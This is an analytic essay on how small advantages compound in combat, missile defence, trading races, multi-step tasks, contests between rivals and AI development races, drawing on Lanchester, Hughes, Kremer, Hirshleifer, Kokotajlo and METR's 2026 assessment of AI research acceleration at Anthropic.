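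Records of 2,894 German fighter pilots show 6,759 claimed victories and 810 pilots killed or captured. On average, then, a pilot lost about 11% of the fights that ended in a recorded victory or defeat. At that rate, the chance of winning 80 fights in a row is about 1 in 8,500. If every pilot had fought until he lost, the chance that at least one of the 2,894 would reach 80 victories would have been 29%.

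That calculation wrongly treats all pilots as equally good. About 25% of pilots lost their first recorded fight, but among those who had won four, only 7% lost the fifth. After about ten fights the rate settled near 3%. Either the weaker pilots had been killed off or the survivors had learned from experience, and the records don't show which. Simkin and Roychowdhury assumed that each pilot's ability was fixed and estimated the spread of abilities that best fitted the data. By their estimate, Richthofen most likely had a 2.5% chance of losing a fight, and about 27% of German pilots were at least as good. They concluded that the top scores were mostly due to luck.

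Their own figures leave a larger role for skill than this suggests. Richthofen's estimated chance of winning each fight was 97.5%, compared with 89.3% for the average pilot, so he was only about 9% more likely to win. Over 80 fights, that difference raises the chance of an unbroken run more than a thousandfold, from 1 in 8,500 to about 13%. Luck still helped decide which of the pilots skilled enough to plausibly reach 80 wins did so.

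Opportunity must also have mattered. If the roughly 780 pilots in Richthofen's class had all fought until they lost, at least 100 should have reached 80 victories, but only he did. Many pilots joined late in the war or rarely looked for a fight. The method also measures only how well a pilot avoided defeat, so a pilot who was unusually good at finding and shooting down aircraft would score faster than others without appearing more skilled.

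The overall German ratio of more than eight victories per defeat is an even weaker measure of how good the pilots were. German pilots often attacked aircraft with weaker armament, and they fought mostly behind their own lines, where a German who was forced down could return to his unit but an Allied pilot became a prisoner. Some victories were also counted more than once.

### Where modest edges gave lopsided results

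The Germans in Italy had a modest edge in quality but still lost ground. The most one-sided results came from edges that were large or combined with another advantage. At 73 Easting, the Americans had better sights and guns, control of the air and better-trained crews. In the JTIDS trials, the aircraft were the same, but the winners had better information.

In both cases, the winners could often shoot before their opponents could reply. The square law lets us estimate how much this helped. Suppose 100 units fight 100 others of equal quality. If one side knocks out 29 of its opponents before they can fire back, it wins with about 70 units left. To do as well without the head start, its units would have to be twice as good. A slightly better sight or an earlier warning can therefore help far more than the same improvement in accuracy, if it decides who fires first.

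The Germans in Italy rarely had that kind of advantage over a whole campaign. Their opponents could see the battle developing, replace their losses and attack again with superior numbers. Richthofen had an even smaller edge per fight than the Germans in Italy, but he could break off a fight that was going badly and choose a better one the next day.

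## Thresholds and ceilings in missile defence, concealment and speed races

Under Lanchester's equations, even the smallest edge helps, because both sides fire continuously and every shot adds to the enemy's losses. But missiles arrive in bursts and the target can shoot them down, so a 10% edge in missile combat can win a battle without loss or achieve nothing, depending on how good the defences are. Concealment, distance and speed also limit what an edge can do.

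### Missiles against interceptors

Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, modelled two fleets that fire missiles at each other in salvos. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, had introduced the model in a book in 1986, and Wills (2022) calls his equations a standard method of understanding cruise missile combat. To find how many ships a fleet loses to one salvo, take the number of well-aimed missiles coming at it, subtract the number it intercepts, and divide by the number of hits that put one ship out of action. If the fleets have A and B ships, then

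B's losses = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

A's losses = (βB − a₃A) / a₁

Here α and β are the number of missiles each ship fires per salvo, a₃ and b₃ are the number each ship can intercept, and a₁ and b₁ are staying power, the number of hits a ship can take before it is out of action. Sinking a ship takes two to four times as many hits. If a fleet can intercept more missiles than the enemy fires, its losses are zero.

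Suppose each fleet has 30 ships, each ship can intercept three missiles per salvo, and one hit puts a ship out of action. Fleet A fires an average of 3.3 missiles per ship and fleet B fires 3. B stops 90 of A's 99 missiles and loses nine ships to the other nine. A stops all 90 of B's missiles. In the second salvo, A fires another 99 missiles at B's remaining 21 ships, which can stop only 63, and the other 36 are more than enough to put them all out of action. A wins in two salvos without losing a ship. Under the square law, A would have lost about 70% of its force with the same 10% edge.

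Now suppose each ship can intercept 3.4 missiles. Each fleet can then stop 102 missiles, so neither ever lands a hit, and A's edge gives it no advantage however many salvos they exchange. The table shows the effect of the same edge against weaker and stronger defences.

| Missiles each ship can intercept | First-salvo hits on B | First-salvo hits on A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 39 | 30 | Both fleets out of action |
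| 2.5 | 24 | 15 | A wins with 15 ships left |
| 2.9 | 12 | 3 | A wins with 27 left |
| 3.0 | 9 | 0 | A wins with all 30 left |
| 3.2 | 3 | 0 | A wins with all 30 left |
| 3.4 | 0 | 0 | No losses on either side |

The edge matters so much in the middle of the table because only the missiles that get through do damage. A fires 10% more missiles than B, but when each ship can intercept 2.9, A lands four times as many hits. Each ship B loses also reduces B's supply of interceptors, so A's next salvo does more damage. If each ship could intercept exactly 3, even a 1% edge in missiles would let A win without loss, though it would need four salvos.

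Extra ships help more than extra missiles, because each ship also brings interceptors and gives the enemy another target. With interception at 2.5, a fleet of 33 ordinary ships would beat 30 and have about 25 left, while the fleet that fires 10% more missiles per ship would have 15 left. Hughes found that a fleet outnumbered two to one needs ships with twice the striking power, twice the defences and twice the staying power to break even. He found that none of these three qualities was consistently the best investment, because the choice depended on everything else about both fleets.

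### Overkill and the first strike

The top row of the table shows a ceiling on the value of firepower. A lands 39 hits on 30 ships, so nine hits achieve nothing. B's missiles are already in the air, so A loses its whole fleet as well. Doubling A's firepower would not save any of its ships, but if every ship on both sides could take two hits, A would win with about 14 left.

Powerful salvos therefore reduce the stronger side's advantage. Bradley Fiske, one of Lanchester's American forerunners, calculated what happens when a force of 1,000 fights one of 500 and each salvo does damage equal to a tenth of the firing side's remaining strength. The larger force finishes with 841, slightly fewer than the 866 it would keep under continuous fire. If each salvo instead does damage equal to the firing side's full strength, the larger force finishes with only 500.

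Hughes found that in the aircraft carrier battles of 1942, one carrier's aircraft could put about one enemy carrier out of action. If three carriers and two strike each other at the same time, the three win but only one survives. Under continuous fire, the three would lose the equivalent of about three-quarters of one carrier. If the two find the enemy and strike first, they leave one opponent facing two, and the smaller fleet should win. The four big carrier battles of that year involved 23 carriers, counting a ship once for each battle it fought, and put 13 of them out of action.

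The side with better scouting can therefore beat a side with better weapons. In the top row of the table, either fleet, even the one with fewer missiles, could destroy the other without loss by firing first. J. V. Chase noticed something similar in 1902 while working on gunfire. He advised the side with weaker guns to use its torpedoes or its ram as early as possible, because sudden destruction would change the calculated outcome most at the start.

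Defence had caught up by the Battle of the Marianas in 1944. American fighters and anti-aircraft guns stopped so many attackers that Hughes could match the result only by subtracting those that were intercepted. The same attacking force was much less effective than it would have been two years earlier.

### Leaky defences

The sharp threshold depends on the assumption in Hughes's model that interceptors stop every missile until they run out, and that every later missile hits. No real defence works this way. If each ship instead has four interceptors per salvo, and each works 85% of the time, the ship still averages 3.4 successes when every interceptor has its own target. But the fleet must assign its interceptors before it knows which will fail, so some missiles get through while other interceptors go to missiles that have already been destroyed.

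In the first exchange, about 12 missiles now hit B and about 10 hit A. A wins in three salvos with about half its ships left. A 10% edge produces a fairly normal victory against a leaky defence, though it made no difference against a perfect defence of the same average strength. The threshold still matters, because B collapses once it has too few interceptors to cover all the incoming missiles, but a fleet can now lose ships before crossing it.

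Armstrong (2005), in *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat*, added chance to Hughes's equations. The resulting model generally matched detailed simulations of 486 scenarios very well, but it was less accurate when the missiles' results were correlated. Correlated failures are plausible, since one software fault or jammed radar can disable many interceptors at once. A fleet that appears safely above the threshold could therefore suffer heavy losses if its interceptors fail together.

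Tests of the original model support its arithmetic more than its ability to predict battles. Thomas Beall, one of Hughes's students, applied simple equations for gunfire and salvos to 14 naval battles from the two world wars and reproduced the main results. But he had to supply the facts of each battle, including which ships opened fire, when, and how often they hit. Hughes concluded that no model, however detailed, could have predicted the battles without such facts. Another student, Jeffrey Cares, compared the salvo model with 275 battles in a computer war game. The largest differences between the two arose because ships fired at targets that others were already attacking, and because the larger force wasted more of its missiles on overkill.

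### Fighting an enemy who can't be seen

A force with no interceptors can protect itself by hiding. In 1962 S. J. Deitchman adapted Lanchester's equations to guerrilla war, where the guerrillas can see the soldiers but the soldiers can't see them. MacKay (2018), in *When Lanchester met Richardson*, sets out the model. With S soldiers, R guerrillas, and a and c for the effectiveness of each side's fire, it is

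dR/dt = −aRS and dS/dt = −cR

The first equation describes unaimed fire and the second describes aimed fire. The quantity aS² − 2cR stays constant throughout the fight, and the army wins if it is positive.

At the start, each soldier hits guerrillas at a rate s = aR. The army wins if sS² is more than twice cR². Under the square law, which assumes both sides aim their fire, sS² would only have to exceed cR². Concealment helps the guerrillas by making s small to begin with. The factor of two arises because blind fire hits fewer guerrillas as their numbers fall.

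Finding a concealed enemy can matter more than having modestly better weapons. If 1,000 soldiers fight 100 guerrillas, and blind fire makes each soldier one-sixtieth as effective as a guerrilla, the army loses with about 17 guerrillas left. With rifles that are 10% better, the army still loses, with about 8 guerrillas left. If informers instead let the army rule out half the area, its fire becomes twice as dense, and it wins with about 630 soldiers left.

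Real guerrillas usually slip away instead of fighting to the finish, and both sides recruit. MacKay added recruitment by borrowing from Lewis Richardson's theory of arms races, in which each side builds up in response to the other. With aimed fire on both sides, weak antagonism let one side win and strong antagonism led to stalemate. With Deitchman's guerrilla equations, both led to stalemate. An army with a real advantage may therefore be unable to defeat an enemy who can hide and recruit.

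Rinaldi, Gragnani and colleagues (2022), in *A theoretical analysis of complex armed conflicts*, include a limit on how much damage one fighter can do even when enemies are plentiful. In a war between two groups, each fighter facing x enemies destroys or captures them at the rate

x / (k + sx)

where k reflects the time needed to find and attack an enemy, and s is now the time needed to deal with each one afterwards, for example by guarding prisoners. The rate can never exceed 1/s. If k is 100 and s is 1, being 10% quicker at finding enemies raises the rate by about 9% when there are 10 of them, but by less than 1% when there are 1,000.

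The model by Rinaldi and colleagues also has sharp thresholds. Two armies can remain in a stalemate until a very small increase in one side's recruitment makes the stalemate impossible, and the other side then dies out. Before that point, the same increase would barely change the size of the armies. Rinaldi and colleagues conclude that such conflicts may be unpredictable even with very good data, because nobody can measure the conditions precisely enough to know how close the threshold is.

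Hidden targets also remove the sharp threshold from missile combat. *Salvo Combat With Area Fire* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an earlier model of ships fighting truck-mounted missile launchers. The launchers had no active defences and little staying power, but they were partly concealed, so the ships had to fire at an area. If 30 such launchers are spread out and each incoming missile has a 1% chance of destroying any particular one, a salvo of 90 missiles destroys about 18 launchers and a salvo of 99 destroys about 19. A 10% larger salvo always helps a little, but as salvos grow, more of the missiles land where no launchers are left.

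Being conspicuous is a further disadvantage when there are several enemies. MacKay gives the example of a three-way duel in which the players hit 80%, 60% and 40% of the time. Chance decides who shoots next, and everyone aims at the most accurate surviving opponent. The best shot wins only 8 times in 27, the second-best 9 times and the worst 10 times, because the other two both start by shooting at the best. But the result depends on what the players want. When MacKay and his colleagues modelled armies that want to finish with more survivors than their rivals, they found that either one army can beat the others combined or all of them are destroyed.

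### A defender who only has to frustrate the attack

Crowding can make numbers useless even when everyone is visible. In MacKay's target-rich battle, 100 highly effective greens beat 1,000 crowded reds who could not all bring their weapons to bear. With R₀ for the reds' initial number, the equations for the early part of the fight are

dR/dt = −gGR/R₀ and dG/dt = −rG

R does not appear in the second equation, so adding reds would not make the greens fall faster. It would only leave more reds for later. If 2,000 reds had started, about 570 would remain when half the greens had fallen, compared with 82 in the original battle. Those 570 would be enough to win if they could all then open fire, so reserves matter even when they can't join in at first.

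Horwood, MacKay and Price argue in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* that an outnumbered air force can gain an advantage by attacking a large formation in small groups. In the Battle of Britain, Trafford Leigh-Mallory wanted to gather fighters into "Big Wings" before attacking, but these took so long to assemble that they often arrived after the bombs had fallen. Keith Park sent up one or two squadrons at a time to reach the bombers early. His small groups had plenty of targets inside a large formation, and the German escorts found them hard to catch. Park only needed to break up the formation and keep it from hitting the airfields, so that his squadrons could fight again the next day.

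The figures support him, though not strongly. Horwood and colleagues report exponents for numbers of 0.8 for the Royal Air Force (RAF) and 1.3 for the Luftwaffe, so the British gained nothing from massing their fighters, while the Germans may have gained a little. The exponents come from Johnson and MacKay's analysis of daily totals and depend heavily on accurate loss records. RAF pilots overclaimed most on busy days, and using their claims in place of actual German losses gives exponents of 1.5 for the RAF and 0.8 for the Luftwaffe, which would have suggested that Big Wings worked.

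Records of individual encounters over North Vietnam between 1965 and 1967 are better evidence. Horwood and colleagues examined 82 encounters involving American F-4 fighters and 157 involving F-105 fighter-bombers. American losses did not depend significantly on the number of aircraft on either side. North Vietnamese losses to F-4s rose with the numbers on both sides, which gave the Americans reason to send large groups and the North Vietnamese reason to send small ones. Aircraft numbers explained only about 23% of the variation, because most encounters involved few aircraft and much luck.

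In the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina had roughly ten times as many aircraft as the British had Sea Harriers. Nigel Ward, who commanded one of the two Sea Harrier squadrons, sent his aircraft out in pairs. He reasoned that two pilots among 10 or 15 enemies could easily keep track of each other, while their opponents would struggle to tell friend from foe. Argentine pilots who detected a patrol often dropped their bombs and turned back without a fight. This was a success for the British, although it left the exchange ratio unchanged. Ward also argued that low-level patrols would have saved ships that the other squadron's high patrols failed to protect. Horwood and colleagues are less sure, because high patrols were easier to see and so may also have deterred some attackers.

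Frustrating each attack is enough only while the defender can replace its losses and the attacker has some reason to stop. In the first half of 1944, the Luftwaffe destroyed 2,216 enemy aircraft by day over Germany and lost 2,010 of its own, but it could not keep up as American combat sorties in Europe rose from about 50,000 in 1943 to 560,000 in 1944 and the Germans ran short of pilots and fuel. In 1991, the American-led coalition overwhelmed Iraq's air defences and lost only one aircraft to ground fire for every 1,800 combat sorties.

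### How distance weakens the stronger side

Distance protects a weaker side much as concealment does. In 1943 American bombers over Germany suffered heavy losses once their escorts had to turn back, however well the escorts had protected them until then. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding generalised this effect as the loss-of-strength gradient, meaning that the farther from home a country fights, the less of its strength it can use.

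Suppose two countries each lose 10% of their strength for every 1,000 kilometres from home, and one is 10% stronger at home than the other. The stronger country keeps its advantage on its rival's territory only if they are less than about 900 kilometres apart. Beyond that, each is stronger at home, and neither can conquer the other. A country with a 50% advantage would still be stronger on its rival's territory at distances up to about 3,800 kilometres.

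Bases near the enemy reduce the strength a military loses over distance. Boulding thought this loss-of-strength gradient was becoming less important because transport was getting cheaper and aircraft and missiles could reach much farther. A later critic answered that air power still does not replace troops stationed close to the fighting. They can both be right, since it is easier to destroy something at long range than to occupy it. A contest fought entirely over computer networks may have almost no gradient, in which case weaker sides would lose the protection that distance has traditionally given them.

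### Races measured in millionths of a second

In a race, the smallest lead can win the whole prize, and a bigger lead wins nothing more. Thousands of these races take place on stock markets every day. When the price of an American share index jumps in Chicago, many offers to trade related assets elsewhere become outdated. Fast traders rush to buy or sell at the old prices, which is called latency arbitrage, while the firms that posted the offers rush to cancel them. Exchanges process messages one at a time, so one always arrives first, even if everyone sees the news at the same moment and has equally good equipment.

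Normal market data do not show these races because they leave out failed messages. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message records for the shares of 350 large companies over 43 days in 2015. The records contain about 2.2 billion messages, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel the same offer, some succeeded and some failed, and they acted too close together to be reacting to each other.

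Each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Messages arriving at random would have produced fewer than four apparent races a day. The winner most commonly beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average margin was 79 millionths. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers let the winner's overtake it.

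Six firms won 82% of the races for these large companies' shares, and the same six were the first losers in about 85%. The most successful firm won 21% and was the first loser in another 18%. A firm therefore had to be extremely fast to compete, but no firm was fast enough to consistently beat the other leading firms. Firms outside the top six had posted 58% of the offers (by value) that racers took at out-of-date prices, and they rarely tried to cancel in time.

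The average race was worth about £2, and only one race in a hundred for the large companies' shares was worth more than about £45. About a fifth of races showed a loss one second later, generally because the midpoint between the buying and selling prices had not moved past the price at which the winner traded. A winner can gain at most the difference between the old and new prices, multiplied by the number of shares on offer at the old price, so a firm that arrives a full second ahead of its rivals gains no more than one that arrives a millionth of a second ahead.

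Total profits from races are large for the few firms involved but small for the market. Races accounted for about a fifth of trading by value, but their profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or £42 for every £1 million traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that these profits total about £60 million a year in Britain and about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The global figure is extrapolated from one exchange and ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how long a race can last. It excludes bonds, currencies and other assets, and any other profits that speed makes possible.

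Races in the 100 largest companies' shares produced about £106,000 a day on this exchange. The leading firm won 21% of these races, which earned it about £22,000 a day if they were of average value. A system fast enough to win every race would raise that less than fivefold, and any further speed would add nothing. The size of the prize sets this ceiling, so the ceiling would be much higher in a race where one win gives access to something valuable, as when attackers try to exploit a software flaw before its owner installs a patch.

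The rules of the contest also determine what a lead is worth. Aquilina and colleagues discuss replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short time and processes them together. The fastest firms would keep their speed, but arriving a few millionths of a second early would earn them almost nothing. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races in this way would reduce investors' costs from the gap between buying and selling prices by about 17%.

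## How edges accumulate over time, and how rivals catch up

Small edges can grow large when what happens at one step affects the next, as in a long project or a war. An agent that fails at step 40 may never reach step 41, and a side that captures money or territory can use it in the next fight. In a stock-market race, by contrast, the winner collects a few pounds, and a minute later the same firms race again from level positions. Small edges can also disappear when rivals copy whatever put the leader ahead.

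### Chains of steps

The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 model of production after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure led to the breakup of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In the model, making a product takes many tasks, and one bad mistake can ruin it. Output depends on multiplying together the quality of work at each task, and a firm can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones.

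If every step must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, the chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. Here are the chances for two agents of nearly equal reliability:

| Steps | 99.5% reliable per step | 99% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99% |
| 10 | 95% | 90% |
| 100 | 61% | 37% |
| 500 | 8% | 0.7% |

An agent with a 0.5% error rate per step is about 12 times as likely to complete 500 steps without an error as an agent with a 1% error rate. Half a percentage point matters this much because it halves the error rate, so the better agent can take 138 steps instead of 69 before its chance of success falls to 50%.

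The gap in percentage points is widest at about 138 steps, where one agent succeeds 50% of the time and the other 25%. On much shorter chains both usually succeed, and on much longer ones both usually fail. So a small edge in reliability matters most on tasks near the limit of what the better agent can do.

One weak step can cancel an edge everywhere else. Suppose the better agent is 99.5% reliable on each of 99 steps but has only a 50% chance of completing the hundredth. It finishes the task 30% of the time, less often than an agent that is 99% reliable on all 100 steps.

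For the same reason, good components are worth most alongside other good components. Suppose there are two projects that each need two tasks to succeed, and four workers, two who succeed 90% of the time and two who succeed 50% of the time. If each project gets one worker of each kind, each succeeds 45% of the time, for an average of 0.9 successes across the two. Putting the two good workers together raises that average to 1.06, because their project succeeds 81% of the time and the other 25%. Kremer used this to explain why the best workers tend to end up in the same firms.

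### Reading time horizons as error rates

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

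If a model is equally likely to make a fatal error in each hour of work, doubling its horizon means halving its error rate. On a one-hour task, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 97% of the time, and a model from 3.6 months earlier with a 13.5-hour horizon succeeds 95% of the time, a difference few users would notice. On a 100-hour task, the newer model succeeds 8% of the time and the older one 0.6%.

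The constant error rate is a simplification, and the horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would affect all models alike, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the hours given for any one model.

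It is less clear that the horizons apply to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and its errors can be harder to detect. However, the comparison depends on extrapolating from another index, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible.

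Judgement may be the weak step in long projects. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a project needs a good research question as well as good code, halving the error rate in the code may barely change the result.

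### Recovering from errors

In the O-ring calculation, every error is fatal, but an agent that notices a mistake can often fix it. If it catches and repairs a share c of its errors, its effective error rate falls from e to e(1 − c). An agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs nine errors in ten completes 500 steps 61% of the time, while one that errs half as often but repairs nothing completes them 8% of the time. Being better at catching and fixing errors can therefore matter more than making fewer of them.

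If both agents repair nine errors in ten, their chances of success over 500 steps are 78% and 61%, so the better one succeeds only 1.3 times as often, instead of 12 times. The 12-fold gap returns at 5,000 steps, where the chances are again 8% and 0.7%. Repairing errors makes the edge less important on tasks of a given length, but it also lets both agents do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success as before.

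The amount of work lost to an error matters as much as the chance of catching it. If agents can repeat a failed step, both always finish, and the better one needs only 0.5% fewer attempts. If every error sends an agent back to the beginning, the better one needs about 2,250 steps on average to get through a chain of 500, while the other needs about 15,100, so the same edge saves 85% of the work.

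One side can make its opponent's errors more damaging by attacking before the opponent corrects them, as the Americans did at the Battle of 73 Easting.

### How decisive a contest is

A chain of steps leaves out the opponent, so economists describe contests with a contest success function. The best-known one comes from Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying, published in 1980. If one side brings effective strength x and the other y, the first side wins with probability

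p = xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

Here m is the decisiveness parameter. When m is 1, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. As m rises, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 100%. A side with a 10% edge in strength wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 62% when it is 5 and 87% when it is 20.

Contests made up of many independent encounters have a high m. In a linear-law battle where one side has a 10% edge in quality, the better side's chances of winning correspond to an m of about 4 with 10 men a side, 11 with 100 and 43 with 1,000.

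A small edge in the chance of winning can bring a much larger edge in profit, because both sides pay to compete. Suppose the prize is worth £100, one side gets 10% more strength for its money, and each side spends whatever maximises its expected gain. If m is 1, both spend about £25, and they gain £27 and £23 on average. If m is 1.8, the better side wins only 54% of the time, but both spend about £45, so their average gains are £9.60 and £1.05. The better side then has about nine times as much profit to invest in the next contest.

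### When rivals coexist and when one takes all

In a 1995 paper on anarchy, Jack Hirshleifer analysed rivals who fight each round with resources they won in earlier ones. Here p is each side's share of the resources, not its chance of winning. Suppose both sides start with equal resources and spend the same fraction of them on fighting, but one fights 10% more effectively. If that side's resources are s times its rival's in one round, they are (1.1s)ᵐ times its rival's in the next.

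When m is below 1, the ratio settles at 1.1 to the power m/(1 − m). The better side ends up with 52% of the resources if m is 0.5, and 70% if m is 0.9. When m is 1, the ratio grows by 10% every round without limit, and the better side has 92% of the resources after 25 rounds. When m is 2, its share over the first five rounds is 55%, 64%, 79%, 95% and 99.7%.

Hirshleifer therefore concluded that rivals can coexist stably only if m is below 1. At exactly 1, a 10% edge barely affects the result of a single contest, but it decides a long series in which winnings go back into the fight. He added that each side must have enough to live on. If a side needs a third of the resources to survive, it won't last at an m of 0.9, because the formula leaves it with only 30%.

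A weaker side can escape this result if it has income that its rival can't capture, or if others help it. Hirshleifer also treats each rival as a single actor, whereas many real contests are between coalitions.

### United and divided opponents

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model a contest between a movement that wants to stop AI from replacing human workers and one that wants AI used without such limits. Each movement has one or more parts. The movements fight a series of battles, as in the gambler's ruin, with parts in place of chips. A movement wins the contest once its victories exceed its defeats by the number of parts its opponent started with.

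The odds in each battle depend on how much strength each side has per part. The model raises the ratio of these strengths to the power 1/R, the decisiveness parameter, where R is the amount of randomness. Splitting a movement gives it more counters but makes each one weaker.

Suppose a movement faces a united opponent with 10% more total strength, and the decisiveness parameter R is 1. The movement wins 48% of the time if it is united, 40% if split in two, 30% if split in three and 18% if split in five. Division lowers its chances much more when battles are more decisive. When R is 5, splitting in two cuts the movement's chance of winning from 38% to 2%, because the opponent, though only 10% stronger in total, has more than twice the strength of each part it fights.

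Park and Tegmark prove that unity is always best against a strong enough opponent, but their formula can favour some division against a weak one. For example, if the opponent has equal total strength but is split into 15 parts, a united movement wins 93% of the time and a movement split into five parts wins 99.6%. The united movement has only one counter, so a single unlucky defeat finishes it. Real coalitions rarely lose everything in one battle, so the apparent benefit of division probably comes from the assumption that a defeated counter is lost entirely.

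In the model, a larger coalition forms only if every member agrees to an upfront sacrifice, which is worthwhile only if it is less than the rise in the chance of winning multiplied by the value of victory. Going from two parts to one in the first example raises the chance by 8 percentage points, so a member should give up at most 8% of what victory is worth. People who care little about the future, or who underestimate the threat, will refuse even smaller sacrifices. Park and Tegmark's example is the digital artists who decided in 2022 to wait and see whether image generators threatened their work. Within a year, the generators had improved so much that many artists lost their income.

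### A lead in time and a lead in ability

An AI developer can build on its lead by using its best models to develop better ones. In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this could give one developer a decisive strategic advantage even if progress was gradual. He restated and corrected the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

Kokotajlo uses "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thinks a 30-year technological lead was enough for domination during and after the Industrial Revolution, though not for much of earlier history. If the lead required shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a soft takeoff. Leads of that length are fairly common today, and he thinks a company could keep one for a few years by hoarding its ideas. Industrial spies had decades to steal from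 a whole economy, but in a soft takeoff they would have at most a few years to penetrate a single company.

He later realised that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the world produces 100 new ideas a year and one company has 300 that nobody else has, that company is three years ahead. If the world speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put it less than four months ahead, and it would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead. A company that produces only a small share of the world's new ideas will struggle to hoard that many.

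A reader asked whether domination depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered that it might. Under his assumptions, the speed-up alone seems to make no difference. When progress becomes ten times faster, the company's lead in time and the lead it needs both shrink to a tenth. To get closer to domination, the company has to discover ideas faster than its rivals do.

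Whether it can do so depends on how strongly ability feeds back into progress. Suppose one developer starts with 10% more ability than its rival, neither learns from the other, and both grow according to the same law. The table shows the leader's advantage after its ability has grown tenfold and a hundredfold.

| Doubling ability multiplies the pace of progress by | Lead after tenfold growth | Lead after hundredfold growth |
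|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 100% | 1,000% |

In the middle row, both developers grow exponentially. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The "dominance doctrine" holds that a slight lead in AI can only widen. This is true of the absolute gap in every row, but the ratio between the leader and its rival grows only in the bottom row.

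Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive lead is possible if research is concentrated enough. He estimates that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably get one. Leaks may also not speed up as much as research, which would make hoarding research easier than in the past.

### Research acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence on this feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

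Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's combined benchmark score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

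METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

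Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour needed rises with the square of the speed-up, to 4 to 9 times as much. Because ideas also get harder to find, she settles on roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

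If Cotra is right, large gains in labour produce only small gains in research speed. When ten times the labour only doubles the pace, a developer whose AI researchers are 10% more productive than a rival's advances only about 3% faster. A slight edge would therefore be unlikely to matter quickly, although it could still compound.

Compounding would require something like the bottom row of the table. Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, so a rate that doubles because of AI suggests stronger feedback than exponential growth, though this is only one year of data from one company. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, but that such a shortage could still slow progress later.

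Outsiders may not notice this kind of lead until late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is the hoarding Kokotajlo described, and it prevents outsiders from fully checking METR's conclusions.

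### How rivals catch up

Kokotajlo noted that a company that hoards its innovations may lose to competitors that sell theirs. But if a company sells access to a model, rivals can use it in their research and train their own models on its answers. Employees change jobs and take what they know with them. Even the news that something works helps rivals, who can then skip the approaches that failed.

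If copying an advance takes three months, a competent follower stays about three months behind however fast the leader moves. Stealing the leader's model can close the gap overnight, but the thief doesn't get the staff and computing power that produced it, and so may fall behind again.

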